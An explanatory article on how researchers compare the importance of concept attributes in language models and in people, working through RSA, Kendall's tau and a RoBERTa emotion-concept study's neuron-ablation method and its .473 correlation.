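# Comparing the importance of concept attributes in language models and in people: what a correlation shows

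## What is being compared?

Comparing the importance of attributes can test whether a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text, organises a set of concepts as people do. Researchers estimate how much each attribute on which the concepts differ matters to people and in the model, then correlate the two lists of estimates. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the attributes that matter most to people also tend to matter most in the model. In the clearest case, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared the importance of 14 attributes of 27 emotions and reported an average correlation of .473. The journal *iScience* published the study in 2024 (Tsinghua University, 2024).

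### Concepts, attributes and weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Shea's *Concepts* (2024) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word. In the narrow use, a concept is a mental representation that refers to something and combines freely with other concepts. For example, a person who has the concepts of grief, remorse and envy can think that grief fades, or that remorse is worse than envy. In the broad use, the concept of grief is the information a person draws on when thinking about grief, such as that it is unpleasant, follows a loss and shows in the face. Shea reserves "concept" for the representation and calls the information a "conception".

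By that standard, the emotion study measures conceptions. Ratings and similarity judgments record what people believe about grief, but they do not establish what makes a thought a thought about grief. Shea adds that people draw on different parts of this information on different occasions. Someone who plans to hunt birds thinks about them differently from someone who plans to keep them as pets. How much a given property matters to people may therefore depend on the task.

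An attribute is a property on which people can rate concepts. For emotions, attributes include pleasantness and arousal, meaning how stirred up or calm the emotion feels. Others describe the situation behind the emotion, such as whether it was fair, or the facial expression that goes with it, such as how close it is to a disgusted face. Suppose people rate four emotions on a scale from 1 to 9. For pleasantness, they give joy 9, gratitude 7, sadness 3 and fear 2. For arousal, they give joy 7, gratitude 4, sadness 3 and fear 9.

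A rating belongs to a concept, whereas a weight belongs to an attribute. That fear scores 2 for pleasantness is a rating. How much pleasantness counts when people judge which emotions are alike is its human weight. One old and influential picture of similarity makes the idea exact. On this geometric approach, as Seitz, in *Relative attention across features predicts that common features increase geometric similarity*, describes it, two things become less similar as the sum of the differences between their features grows, and current models add attention, which makes some features count for more than others. With two attributes the distance between two emotions is then

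distance = w₁ × (difference in pleasantness) + w₂ × (difference in arousal),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Joy and gratitude differ by 2 in pleasantness and 3 in arousal; sadness and fear differ by 1 and 6. If both weights are 1, the distances are 5 and 7, and joy and gratitude are the closer pair. Raise the weight of pleasantness to 5 and the distances become 13 and 11, so that sadness and fear are now closer. Nobody's ratings have changed. Two people, or a person and a model, could agree on every rating and still disagree about which emotions resemble each other.

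### Why neurons cannot be matched with minds

A language model is an artificial neural network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe such a network as layers of connected nodes, called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the output. Engineers also call the connection strengths weights, but these are unrelated to the weight of an attribute. Training adjusts the strengths over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well. Most current language models learn to predict the next piece of text, such as "be" after "To be or not to". RoBERTa, the model in the emotion study, learned instead to fill in randomly hidden words.

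A neuron's activation at any moment is a single number. Li and colleagues recorded 36,864 of these numbers for each of the 27 emotions. Their human data were ratings and judgments of similarity. No rule matches a given neuron to anything in the human data. A search also wouldn't find a single neuron for pleasantness to compare with a person's idea of pleasantness, because neural networks, as Millière and Buckner note, represent things by patterns of activation across many units.

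Neuroscientists faced this difficulty before language models existed, when they compared two brains, or a brain and a computer model of vision. In those cases a mapping between the parts is possible in principle, though Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that it can be hard to establish and generally requires separate data. No such mapping is possible between a model's neurons and a person's judgment that grief is like remorse, because the judgment is not a set of parts.

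### Comparing distances instead

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way around the problem, and its title became the name of the method (RSA for short). The method computes how far apart the items lie within each system, then compares the two sets of distances instead of the activity itself.

Two maps of the same country can use different coordinate systems. One might use a grid in miles with its origin in the capital, and the other a grid in kilometres that starts at the coast and points in another direction. A town's coordinates on one map then bear no obvious relation to its coordinates on the other, but a reader can use each map to draw up a table of distances between towns and compare the two tables directly. The corresponding table for concepts is a dissimilarity matrix. It has a row and a column for every concept, and each cell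 holds the distance between two of them. The diagonal is all zeros, since no concept differs from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so only one half is needed. For n concepts that leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances, which is 6 for four emotions and 351 for the 27 in the emotion study.

In a model, the distances come from activations. If a network has just two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4 for joy and 0 and 0 for fear, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between joy and fear is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The same formula works for 36,864 neurons, or for a single neuron, where the distance is the difference between two activations. One popular alternative, 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns, ignores the overall level of activity, so choosing a measure also means choosing what counts as a difference.

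In people, the distances can come from behaviour. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists judgments of dissimilarity, how often people confuse two items, and how long they take to tell them apart. Ratings on a single attribute also give a matrix, in which the distance between two emotions is the difference between their ratings.

The four emotions are enough to show the whole procedure. The middle column below follows from the pleasantness ratings given earlier. The right-hand column contains invented judgments of how dissimilar people find the two emotions.

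| Pair | Distance in pleasantness | Human dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| joy–gratitude | 2 | 3 |
| joy–sadness | 6 | 8 |
| joy–fear | 7 | 7 |
| gratitude–sadness | 4 | 6 |
| gratitude–fear | 5 | 5 |
| sadness–fear | 1 | 4 |

How well does pleasantness account for the judgments? Kendall's tau answers by looking only at order. Take any two rows, say joy–gratitude and joy–sadness. The distance in pleasantness is larger for joy–sadness, and so is the human dissimilarity, so the two columns agree about the order. Six rows allow fifteen such checks. The columns agree in twelve and disagree in three: people find joy and sadness further apart than joy and fear, gratitude and sadness further apart than gratitude and fear, and sadness and fear further apart than joy and gratitude, and pleasantness gives the reverse each time. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided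 by the number of checks:

τ = (12 − 3) / 15 = .60

Tau would be 1 if every order agreed and −1 if every order were reversed. In this example, 80 per cent of the orders agree and tau is .60, so tau is not the percentage that agree. It also cannot be compared directly with the more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two columns follow a straight line and is .85 for the same numbers.

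Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations such as tau because there is seldom good reason to expect that doubling a distance in one system will double it in the other. Tau depends only on the order of the distances, so squaring every human dissimilarity in the table would leave it at .60. Ratings in whole numbers produce many ties, which need some care. In the version of tau that Nili and colleagues recommend for models that predict ties, a tied check adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so pairs that an attribute fails to separate do not raise its tau.

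Once activations have been converted to distances, the matrix no longer shows which features produced them. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes RSA as a measure of the "similarity of similarities" and argues that it leaves open which features those are. This technical point reflects a philosophical dispute about whether a pattern of distances is what a system represents or only a by-product of it.

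### Comparing matrices and comparing weights

These tools have two uses that are easy to confuse. In the first, which is the usual form of RSA, a researcher correlates the model's dissimilarity matrix with people's. The result is a single number, which is high if the emotions that lie far apart for people also lie far apart in the model. This use requires no list of attributes.

A researcher can instead correlate two lists of attribute weights, one for people and one for the model. Li and colleagues define an attribute's human weight as its fit with people's judgments, which is what the tau of .60 in the example measures. Repeating the calculation with other attributes gives the human list. The arousal ratings above produce a tau of −.20, mainly because sadness and fear lie far apart in arousal while people in the example find them fairly alike. If a third attribute, the fairness of the situation,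 has ratings of 7 for joy, 8 for gratitude, 4 for sadness and 2 for fear, its tau is .33. The second list gives each attribute's importance to the model. In the emotion study, this is the accuracy the model loses when researchers switch off the neurons most closely related to the attribute, beyond what it loses when they switch off neurons at random. The losses in this example are invented.

| Attribute | Human weight (tau) | Model importance (points of accuracy lost) |
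|---|---|---|
| pleasantness | .60 | 6 |
| fairness | .33 | 1 |
| arousal | −.20 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is .62. With only three attributes, this provides almost no evidence, but it is the same kind of quantity as the .473 in the emotion study, which has fourteen rows. Each row of the final comparison is an attribute, not an emotion, however many emotions went into the ratings.

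Two matrices can agree even when the weights behind them differ. For example, a person might judge emotions by pleasantness alone, while a model separates them by fairness alone. With the ratings above, their matrices would agree on eleven of the fifteen orders, because the pleasant emotions in the example are also the ones with fair causes. But pleasantness would have a larger weight than fairness for the person and a smaller weight than fairness for the model.

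The weights can also correlate when the matrices differ. A correlation ignores overall size, so if a model's weights were all exactly one tenth of the human weights, the two sets would correlate perfectly. Such a model might arrange emotions mainly by something absent from the list, such as how often their names occur in print, and its matrix could then look quite unlike the human one. Correlated weights are evidence only about the relative importance of the listed attributes.

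Li and colleagues make both kinds of comparison, which makes the two easier to confuse. They compare matrices to find the neurons related to each attribute, then compare weights to get .473. The comparison of weights is the one that bears on whether attributes have the same relative importance in the model as in people.

### Who wants the answer

Emotion scientists have long disagreed about what language does for emotion. On one traditional view, distinct emotions arise from mechanisms in the brain and body, and people use words only to report them afterwards. Constructionists hold that language helps to draw the boundaries between emotions. *The role of language in emotion*, which sets out the constructionist position, likens emotion words to a "glue" that holds together otherwise disparate instances of anger or fear. The two views are hard to test against each other in people, because almost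 everyone has both a body and a language. There are partial exceptions, such as people blind from birth. Li and colleagues cite work showing that they know fairly well which colours resemble which, though they can only have learned this from what others say.

A model trained on text alone is a purer case because everything it has learned about grief comes from language. If the attributes that matter to people also matter in such a model, text carries some information about their relative importance. This would show what a model can learn from language, but Li and colleagues note that their results cannot settle whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

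AI researchers make the comparison to learn whether a model's inner workings are organised in ways people would recognise, because such a model should be easier to interpret and steer. *Journal Paper Published* (2026), a notice from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, carries the abstract of a paper that treats aligning the internal states of language models with human emotion as a fundamental challenge for safety and interpretability. The paper examines whether models encode emotion in a structure analogous to human perception, and whether that structure can be used to control the emotional tone of what a model writes. Accuracy alone cannot answer these questions, because a model could label nearly every sad sentence correctly while relying on attributes that people hardly use. It might then fail on sentences where those attributes and the human ones point to different labels.

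## How did the emotion-concept study compute the two sets of weights?

Li and colleagues estimated the human weights from the answers of about 400 people, who either rated emotions or judged how similar they are. To estimate the corresponding weights for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, they disabled parts of it and recorded how much worse it became at recognising emotions in text. They used this indirect method because researchers disagree about the role of language in emotion.

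### The theories behind the study

The traditional and constructionist views also differ on how one person recognises another's grief. Basic-emotion theorists, the best known of whom is the psychologist Paul Ekman, hold the traditional view. *Neural Representations of Emotions in Visual, Auditory, and Modality‐Independent Regions* describes one version of it, in which the perceiver recognises the emotion directly from a face or a voice, without needing to know what usually causes grief or how it feels. Constructionists point out that the signals vary, since one grieving person weeps and another goes quiet, and that the perceiver needs the concept of grief to recognise both.

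Experiments on people had not settled the matter. An emotion-related cue, such as a word shown before a face, helps people recognise the matching emotion faster and more accurately, but Li and colleagues object that the cue changes how easily people access their knowledge of the emotion, not the knowledge itself. Patients with semantic dementia do lose knowledge, because damage to the front of the temporal lobe erodes their memory for meanings, and they can sort faces only into positive and negative. However, that region also has links to areas that process the senses, so it is hard to be sure that these patients have lost knowledge they got from language. Magnetic stimulation of the brain is accurate only to about a centimetre, which is too imprecise to separate language-derived knowledge from sensory processing.

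A model trained only on text has no sensory experience, so researchers don't have to rule out its influence, and they can switch off the model's neurons one by one. However, the constructionist paper *The role of language in emotion* treats emotion concepts as embodied as well as abstract. In this view, people represent anger partly by re-creating past sensations and actions. RoBERTa has no past sensations or actions to re-create, so experiments on it can test only part of the constructionist account.

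### Rating the emotions

Li and colleagues took their fourteen attributes from several theories of emotion. Two come from work on "core affect", which describes a feeling by how pleasant and how arousing it is. Six are the standard facial expressions of basic-emotion research. The other six come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates the event that caused it. English speakers on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, supplied the ratings.

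| Group | Attributes | Raters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core affects | pleasantness, arousal | 30 | rate how each emotion makes them feel |
| Facial expressions | happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised and disgusted face | 30 | rate how well each emotion fits each face |
| Appraisals | control, fairness, self-relatedness, other-relatedness, expectedness, non-novelty | 299 | recall an event that caused one emotion, and rate the event |

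For the first two groups, raters saw an emotion's name and definition and gave a number from 1 to 9. The faces were composites, one male and one female for each expression.

Appraisals took longer to collect because grief in general has no particular cause that a person could rate. Each rater received one emotion at random, wrote at least 100 words about a situation in which they had felt it, and then identified the event that directly caused the feeling. They rated that event on 38 items, which cover most of the factors in appraisal theories. Li and colleagues reduced the 38 items to six with principal component analysis, a technique that replaces many overlapping scores with a few weighted combinations of them. Self-relatedness and other-relatedness are two of these combinations, so they are less direct measures than a plain question about pleasantness.

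An emotion's score on an attribute is the average of its raters' answers, and some averages come from more raters than others. Thirty people rated the pleasantness of grief, but only about eleven rated the fairness of an event that caused grief, because 299 people were spread over 27 emotions. Each of them also had a different event in mind. Li and colleagues checked the reliability of all fourteen attributes and found that each was significantly better than noise, which is a weak standard for scores that the rest of the analysis depends on.

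The differences between these scores give one dissimilarity matrix for each attribute.

### The human weights

To find out which attributes matter, Li and colleagues asked 61 people to rate how similar pairs of emotions are, from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). The screen showed all the emotion words and "neutral" at once, with black borders marking the two to compare. The researchers did not tell participants what to base their ratings on, and advised them to go with their first impression if they hesitated.

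The researchers discarded the pairs with "neutral" and filled in the few missing answers, about three per person, with the other participants' average. They then subtracted each similarity rating from 10 to get a dissimilarity, so a rating of 8 became a 2. This gave one dissimilarity matrix per person.

An attribute's human weight is the tau between its matrix and people's matrices, as in the earlier example. The six distances in that example gave fifteen pairs whose order could be checked, and the 351 distances here give 61,425. To test whether a weight differed reliably from zero, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, randomly resampling both the participants and the emotions each time. This guards against a result that depends on a few unusual people or words.

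All fourteen attributes passed except arousal and other-relatedness. Arousal's failure is surprising, since in core-affect theory it is one of the two basic dimensions of feeling. People who gave their own first impression of which emotions are alike did not reliably judge two emotions to be different because one was calm and the other stirring.

### Teaching RoBERTa 27 tasks

Li and colleagues needed a task in which damage to the model would show up as errors, so they used a collection of labelled comments from the discussion site Reddit. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues built the collection, which they describe in *GoEmotions* (2020). They removed the most offensive material and selected 58,009 English comments from 482 forums, most of them a sentence or two long. Eighty-two raters, all native English speakers from India, marked the emotions that the writer seemed to express. They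 saw only the comment itself and could choose several of the 27 emotions, or "neutral". For instance, "Guilty of doing this tbph" is labelled remorse.

At least three raters read every comment, and in 94 per cent of cases two or more agreed on a label. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement and lowest for grief and nervousness. Demszky and colleagues tried to balance how often each emotion occurs, but admiration still occurs 30 times as often as grief.

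Li and colleagues kept the labels that a majority of raters had chosen and turned the collection into 27 tasks. In the remorse task, for example, the correct answer is "yes" if the comment has the label remorse and "no" otherwise.

RoBERTa cannot answer such a question without preparation, because it has only learned to fill in hidden words. The usual remedy is to continue the training, which changes the strengths of the model's connections. Li and colleagues wanted to study the knowledge that RoBERTa already had, so they used prompt tuning, which leaves those strengths alone. A prompt in this sense is not a sentence. It is a row of 100 artificial "words", each a list of 768 numbers, that goes in front of the comment. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, and nothing else, to maximise

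P(hidden word = correct answer | prompt, comment),

the probability that RoBERTa fills the hidden position with the right "yes" or "no". Because the result can depend on the random starting point, the researchers trained twelve prompts for each emotion from twelve different starting points (random seeds), 324 prompts in all. They trained on 80 per cent of the comments and tested on a separate 10 per cent.

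Li and colleagues compare a prompt to the cues in the experiments on people, since both put a system in a state of readiness for a particular emotion. But a person in those experiments may read the word "grief", whereas RoBERTa's grief prompt consists only of numbers that training has adjusted to separate comments labelled as grief from other comments. For Li and colleagues, the model's concept of grief is the state RoBERTa enters when it is ready to detect grief in a Reddit comment. Human labels helped to produce that state, as did what RoBERTa had already learned from text.

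The tuned prompts worked fairly well, with average accuracy ranging from 68 per cent for realization (suddenly understanding something) to 96 per cent for gratitude. How good these figures are depends on the mix of "yes" and "no" cases in the tests. The average emotion accounts for less than 3 per cent of the labels in GoEmotions, so on the raw comments a program that always answered "no" would be right about 97 per cent of the time. RoBERTa scored lower than that, which suggests that the tests contained a more even mix. With an equal mix, guessing would score 50 per cent, and 68 per cent would be a modest result.

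Sorting comments into all the categories at once is much harder. *An innovative 3D attention mechanism for multi-label emotion classification* reports an F1 score of .47 for RoBERTa on this task. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the comments that express an emotion and wrongly flags few others. In the same comparison, the original GoEmotions model scored .86 for gratitude and 0 for grief.

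RoBERTa tended to be more accurate on emotions that human raters agreed about more, with a correlation of .797 between accuracy and agreement across the 27 emotions. Li and colleagues infer that the model had learned the understanding of emotions that people share. The correlation could also arise because the labels are noisier where raters disagree, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

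### Finding the neurons for an attribute

RoBERTa passes its input through twelve layers. Its dimensions in the study match those of the smaller standard version, which according to *SCRQE*, a paper on analysing product questions, has about 125 million connection strengths and similar parameters. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which stretches a list of 768 numbers into 3,072 and then compresses it back to 768:

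v = xW₁ᵀ + b₁

output = GELU(v)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the incoming list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of connection strengths, b₁ and b₂ are constants that the network adds, and GELU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The study's neurons are the 3,072 numbers in v in each of the twelve layers, or 36,864 in total.

Li and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations by feeding RoBERTa each prompt without any comment after it, then averaged the activations over the twelve random seeds. This gave every neuron 27 numbers, one per emotion, which they could turn into a dissimilarity matrix in the same way as the ratings.

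The four emotions in the earlier example have pleasantness ratings of 9 for joy, 7 for gratitude, 3 for sadness and 2 for fear. A neuron could have activations of .9, .6, .2 and .1 for them, in the same order. Its smallest distance is between sadness and fear and its largest is between joy and fear, as in the ratings. All fifteen checks agree, so its tau with pleasantness is 1. A neuron with activations of .1, .4, .8 and .9 is most active for the unpleasant emotions, but it has the same distances and also scores 1. The method therefore finds neurons that separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions, whichever kind activates them more.

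The 36,864 neurons and fourteen attributes gave more than half a million values of tau. Every attribute had some neurons with a statistically significant match, and these neurons lay in all twelve layers. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* reports that in newer models that generate text, emotion representations sat in specific regions of the network. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of model and different methods, but the spread across layers may be specific to RoBERTa or to Li and colleagues' method.

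The researchers then ranked all the neurons by their tau with each attribute and took the top of the list. They tried seven cut-offs: 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 neurons, or between 4 and 16 per cent of the total. They describe the resulting groups as distinct populations, but the groups can't be fully distinct at a cut-off of 4,000, because fourteen groups without overlap would need 56,000 neurons and RoBERTa has 36,864. Some neurons must therefore belong to more than one group, and the effect of switching them off counts towards each of those attributes.

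### Switching the neurons off

Li and colleagues then ran the 27 tasks again with one attribute's neurons set to zero. GELU maps zero to zero, so these neurons contribute nothing to the rest of the computation (whether zero fairly represents missing information is a separate question). If RoBERTa then makes more mistakes on the remorse task, those neurons were useful for that task.

Losing thousands of neurons would harm almost any network, whatever the neurons did. The researchers therefore also switched off the same number of neurons at random and took the difference:

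accuracy drop = accuracy without random neurons − accuracy without the attribute's neurons

Suppose RoBERTa gets 85 per cent of the remorse cases right when intact, 78 per cent without 4,000 random neurons and 73 per cent without the 4,000 fairness neurons. The accuracy drop for fairness is 5 points, the difference between 78 and 73. The other 7 points of the fall from 85 to 73 come from losing 4,000 neurons, whichever they are.

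In most of the tasks, removing an attribute's neurons lowered performance more than removing random ones, and the difference was largest at 4,000 neurons. Across all tasks combined, removing the neurons for any attribute except self-relatedness and the disgusted face produced a reliable drop for at least some of the cut-offs, which makes twelve of the fourteen attributes.

Li and colleagues report 34,020 runs in total. Fourteen attributes, 27 tasks, twelve prompts and seven cut-offs account for only 31,752, but fifteen conditions instead of fourteen would give exactly 34,020. The fifteenth was presumably a random group that served as the control for all the attributes. If so, the control affects whether a drop is greater than zero, but not the correlation with the human weights. Within a task, every attribute's score would be measured from the same baseline, and shifting all the scores by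 the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

### From two lists to .473

Each of the 27 tasks now has its own list of fourteen accuracy drops, but there is only one list of human weights. Li and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the human list and the list from each task, such as the remorse task or the joy task. This gave 27 correlations, which averaged .473 at 4,000 neurons.

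The figure of .473 is an average of 27 correlations. Correlating the human weights with each attribute's average drop would probably give a higher figure, because averaging the drops first cancels some of the noise in individual tasks. The bars that Li and colleagues plot for the two lists show average drops, so a reader who compares them by eye may see a closer match than .473 suggests.

For the significance test, the researchers converted each correlation r with Fisher's transformation,

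z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 and makes a t-test more accurate. The average was far above zero, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. This test treats the tasks as the sample, although all 27 correlations reuse the same fourteen human weights, so the tiny p-value is no guide to what would happen with other attributes.

To justify treating the tasks as one sample, Li and colleagues looked for signs that the tasks fell into separate groups, such as emotions that depend heavily on fairness and emotions that hardly depend on it. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of values has more than one peak, to every attribute at every cut-off. None of the 98 tests was significant (lowest p = .127). They take this as a hint that a single mechanism supports the recognition of all the emotions. That inference goes well beyond what the test shows, because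 with only 27 values the test could easily miss two real groups, and a single broad peak is compatible with large differences between emotions.

The correlation rose as the number of neurons removed increased from 1,500 to 4,000, then fell towards 6,000, so .473 is the highest of seven results. Li and colleagues suggest floor and ceiling effects. If RoBERTa loses few neurons, it can compensate whichever attribute they belong to, and the fourteen drops are all small. If it loses very many, it does badly in every case, and the drops are also hard to tell apart. Overlap would add to the second effect, because fourteen groups of 6,000 need 84,000 members from the same 36,864 neurons. The groups therefore share more neurons than smaller groups would, and the damage becomes more alike. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody predicted the peak at 4,000.

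The attributes that failed on the human side are not the ones that failed in the model:

| Attribute | Human weight | Model importance |
|---|---|---|
| arousal | not significant | significant |
| other-relatedness | not significant | significant |
| self-relatedness | significant | not significant |
| disgusted face | significant | not significant |
| the other ten | significant | significant |

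Ten of the fourteen attributes matter on both sides, an overlap that chance would produce most of the time. If two of the fourteen attributes failed in each list at random, the lists would have no failures in common in about 73 per cent of cases. The criteria also differed, since a human weight had to pass a much stricter threshold than an accuracy drop. The evidence for agreement is therefore the correlation of .473 between the sizes of the weights and the drops, not the number of attributes that pass on both sides.

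### The authors' reading

In the preprint, Li and colleagues present their results as "causal evidence in support of a language-based mechanism for emotion inference" and as support for constructionism. The word "causal" fits their intervention on RoBERTa. Its performance fell when they removed neurons, so those neurons did contribute to the tasks. They did not intervene on any person, so their evidence linking the model to people is the correlation between the two lists.

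Li and colleagues are more cautious in their *iScience* abstract, where they offer a proof of concept that a language model can learn about emotions without sensory or bodily experience. They also refer to "generative emotion inference", which is a generous term because, according to the preprint, RoBERTa fills in "yes" or "no". Tsinghua University returned to the stronger reading in its announcement, calling the findings crucial evidence for the role of language in how people understand emotion.

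Li and colleagues qualify that reading in their preprint. They accept that people may also understand emotions through sensory and bodily experience, and that it is hard to verify any causal mechanism in the human brain conclusively. They use the disgusted face to show where language may fall short. People's similarity judgments reflect this attribute, and some of RoBERTa's neurons track it, yet removing those neurons harmed the model no more than removing random ones. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that knowledge about a disgusted face becomes useful only in combination with the sight of one. They raise a similar possibility for self-relatedness, but say they cannot tell from their data whether either is true.

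## What does a human attribute weight measure?

In the emotion study, the disgusted face has a significant human weight, which means that people tend to see emotions as dissimilar when they differ in how well they fit that face. People could have produced the same weight without picturing a disgusted face when they compared grief with remorse, because they might have judged by something that goes along with disgusted faces, such as unpleasantness. How much researchers can learn from a weight about what people rely on depends on how they calculate it.

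### Three quantities called "weight"

Nobody in Li and colleagues' study rated the importance of an attribute, so the study has no direct human weights. To get a direct weight, researchers could ask people to rate, from 1 to 9, how important pleasantness is when they decide whether two emotions are alike, and then average the ratings.

A marginal weight comes from the similarity judgments and takes one attribute at a time:

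marginal weight of attribute k = τ(Dₖ, H)

Here Dₖ is the dissimilarity matrix for attribute k, and H is the matrix of people's judgments. The calculation doesn't use the other attributes. All fourteen human weights in the emotion study are marginal weights, so each measures how well that attribute alone predicts the order of people's judgments.

A unique weight takes the other attributes into account. Researchers assume that the judged dissimilarity of two emotions i and j is a weighted sum of their distances on all the attributes,

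H(i, j) = β₀ + β₁D₁(i, j) + β₂D₂(i, j) + … + β₁₄D₁₄(i, j) + error,

and choose the β's that make the total of the squared errors as small as possible. If fairness has a β of .3, two emotions that lie one unit further apart in fairness, and no further apart in anything else, should seem .3 units more dissimilar. The w₁ and w₂ in the geometric picture of similarity are weights of this kind. A tau is a safe guide to them only if the attributes are unrelated to one another.

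### How an unused attribute gets a high weight

Suppose people judge emotions by pleasantness and nothing else. Their judgments are a little noisy, so the Pearson correlation between distances in pleasantness and judged dissimilarities is .80. Another attribute on the list is smile-likeness, meaning how well an emotion fits a smiling face. Pleasant emotions tend to go with smiles, and the distances on the two attributes correlate .90. In this invented example smile-likeness influences nobody's judgments, but it correlates with them all the same:

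.90 × .80 = .72

Taus do not multiply exactly this way, but the pattern is similar. If the distances were normally distributed, the two taus would be about .59 and .51. Judging by the marginal weights alone, smile-likeness would seem to matter nearly as much as pleasantness.

Fitting both attributes together corrects the mistake. With every variable on a common scale, the unique weights are

β for smile-likeness = (.72 − .90 × .80) / (1 − .90²) = 0

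β for pleasantness = (.80 − .90 × .72) / (1 − .90²) = .80

Each numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that runs through the other attribute. For smile-likeness, nothing remains.

The emotion study includes both pleasantness and the happy face, which probably overlap a good deal, and some of the other attributes may overlap too. We therefore can't tell from the human weights which of the overlapping attributes people use. If the model's scores reflect the same overlap, the two lists may agree partly for that reason.

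Unique weights have their own weakness, because they depend on how well researchers measured each attribute. Suppose that people still judge by true pleasantness alone, and that 20 per cent of the variation in the measured pleasantness distances is noise but smile-likeness is measured without noise.

| Attribute | Marginal weight | Unique weight | Marginal weight, noisy pleasantness | Unique weight, noisy pleasantness |
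|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasantness | .80 | .80 | .72 | .39 |
| smile-likeness | .72 | 0 | .72 | .41 |

Smile-likeness still influences nobody, but it now has the larger unique weight because it carries information about true pleasantness that the noisy ratings have lost. The emotion study could have the same problem, because its fairness scores average far fewer answers than its pleasantness scores. In a joint fit, some of the weight that belongs to fairness could go to better-measured attributes that correlate with it. An attribute missing from the list is the extreme case, since all of its influence must go either to its correlates or into the error.

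### Fitting the weights together

Neuroscientists have met the same problem when comparing artificial networks with brains and behaviour. Standard RSA gives every neuron in a network an equal say in the distances, which Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, call the "equal weights" assumption. If the correlation between two activation patterns x and y measures their similarity, and both patterns are standardised, then

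similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / p

where p is the number of neurons. Feature-reweighted RSA gives each neuron its own weight:

similarity = Σ βᵢxᵢyᵢ / p

Kaniuth and Hebart applied this to three image-recognition networks, fitting the weights to brain recordings and to how people arranged pictures of objects by similarity. The fit improved markedly, and in some comparisons a different network fit best.

Some layers of these networks have 802,816 neurons, whereas the largest picture set has 118 pictures, which give only 6,903 pairs. With so many weights to choose, an ordinary regression could fit almost anything, including noise. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore penalised large weights and tested the result on held-out data. The penalty helps prediction, but it also spreads weight across correlated features. In the noise-free pleasantness example, a mild penalty (adding .1 to each attribute's variance in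 the calculation) would change the unique weights from .80 and 0 to .58 and .18. The weights that predict best therefore don't always best describe what people use.

*Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2016) came closer to what the emotion study would need, because it weighted attributes that people had named. Volunteers described 96 pictures of objects, using both categories ("mammal") and visible features ("tail"). The researchers turned each description into a table of distances, fitted a weighted sum of the tables with no negative weights, and tested it on pictures left out of the fitting. They also merged descriptions that correlated above .9, because near-duplicates make the weights unstable.

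Categories almost fully explained people's similarity judgments, and adding visual features did not significantly improve the explanation. In the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects, categories and features each explained a significant part of the activity, but combining them did not explain significantly more. The two sets largely explained the same part of the activity. A list of marginal weights would have shown that both sets explained the activity, but not that they overlapped.

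A joint fit also has to hold for people and items that were not used to fit it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) offers a way to test this by holding out both people and stimuli. With 27 emotions and fourteen attributes, such a test would be demanding, since leaving out even five emotions removes 120 of the 351 pairs. It would still be worth doing, and because Li and colleagues have made their data public, other researchers could calculate unique weights without running a new experiment.

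### What psychologists have meant by a weight

Psychologists also disagree about whether people compare things by distance at all. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, pointed out that a distance is the same in both directions, while people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each thing as a set of features:

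S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The first term covers the features that a and b share, and the other two cover the features that only one of them has. The function f measures how salient the features are, and θ, α and β set how much shared and distinctive features count. Grief and remorse, for instance, are both unpleasant and concern something that has happened, but only remorse requires having done wrong. The effect of this difference on their similarity depends on how salient the wrongdoing is and how much people attend to differences.

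The attention people give to an attribute varies with the question they are asked. Tversky had one group choose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group choose which was more different. In the first group, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. In the second, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanys. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could find more similarities and more differences between them. Li and colleagues derived dissimilarities from ratings of similarity, which assumes that difference is the reverse of similarity. That assumption usually does little harm. When Tversky collected both kinds of rating for 21 pairs of countries, they correlated −.98. But the weights might have been somewhat different if people had rated how different the emotions are.

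Tversky also has evidence on whether people can report what matters to them. Forty-eight people rated the similarity of twelve vehicles, and forty others listed each vehicle's features. Predictions based on counts of shared and distinctive features correlated .72 with the similarity ratings. Giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned raised the correlation to .87, and deriving the weights from the similarity ratings raised it to .94. The last model had an advantage because it was fitted to the same ratings it was tested on. Still, Tversky's explanation for the gap is plausible. People may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on similarity. Direct ratings of importance could have the same fault, so they would be a useful addition to the emotion study but not a standard for correcting the other weights.

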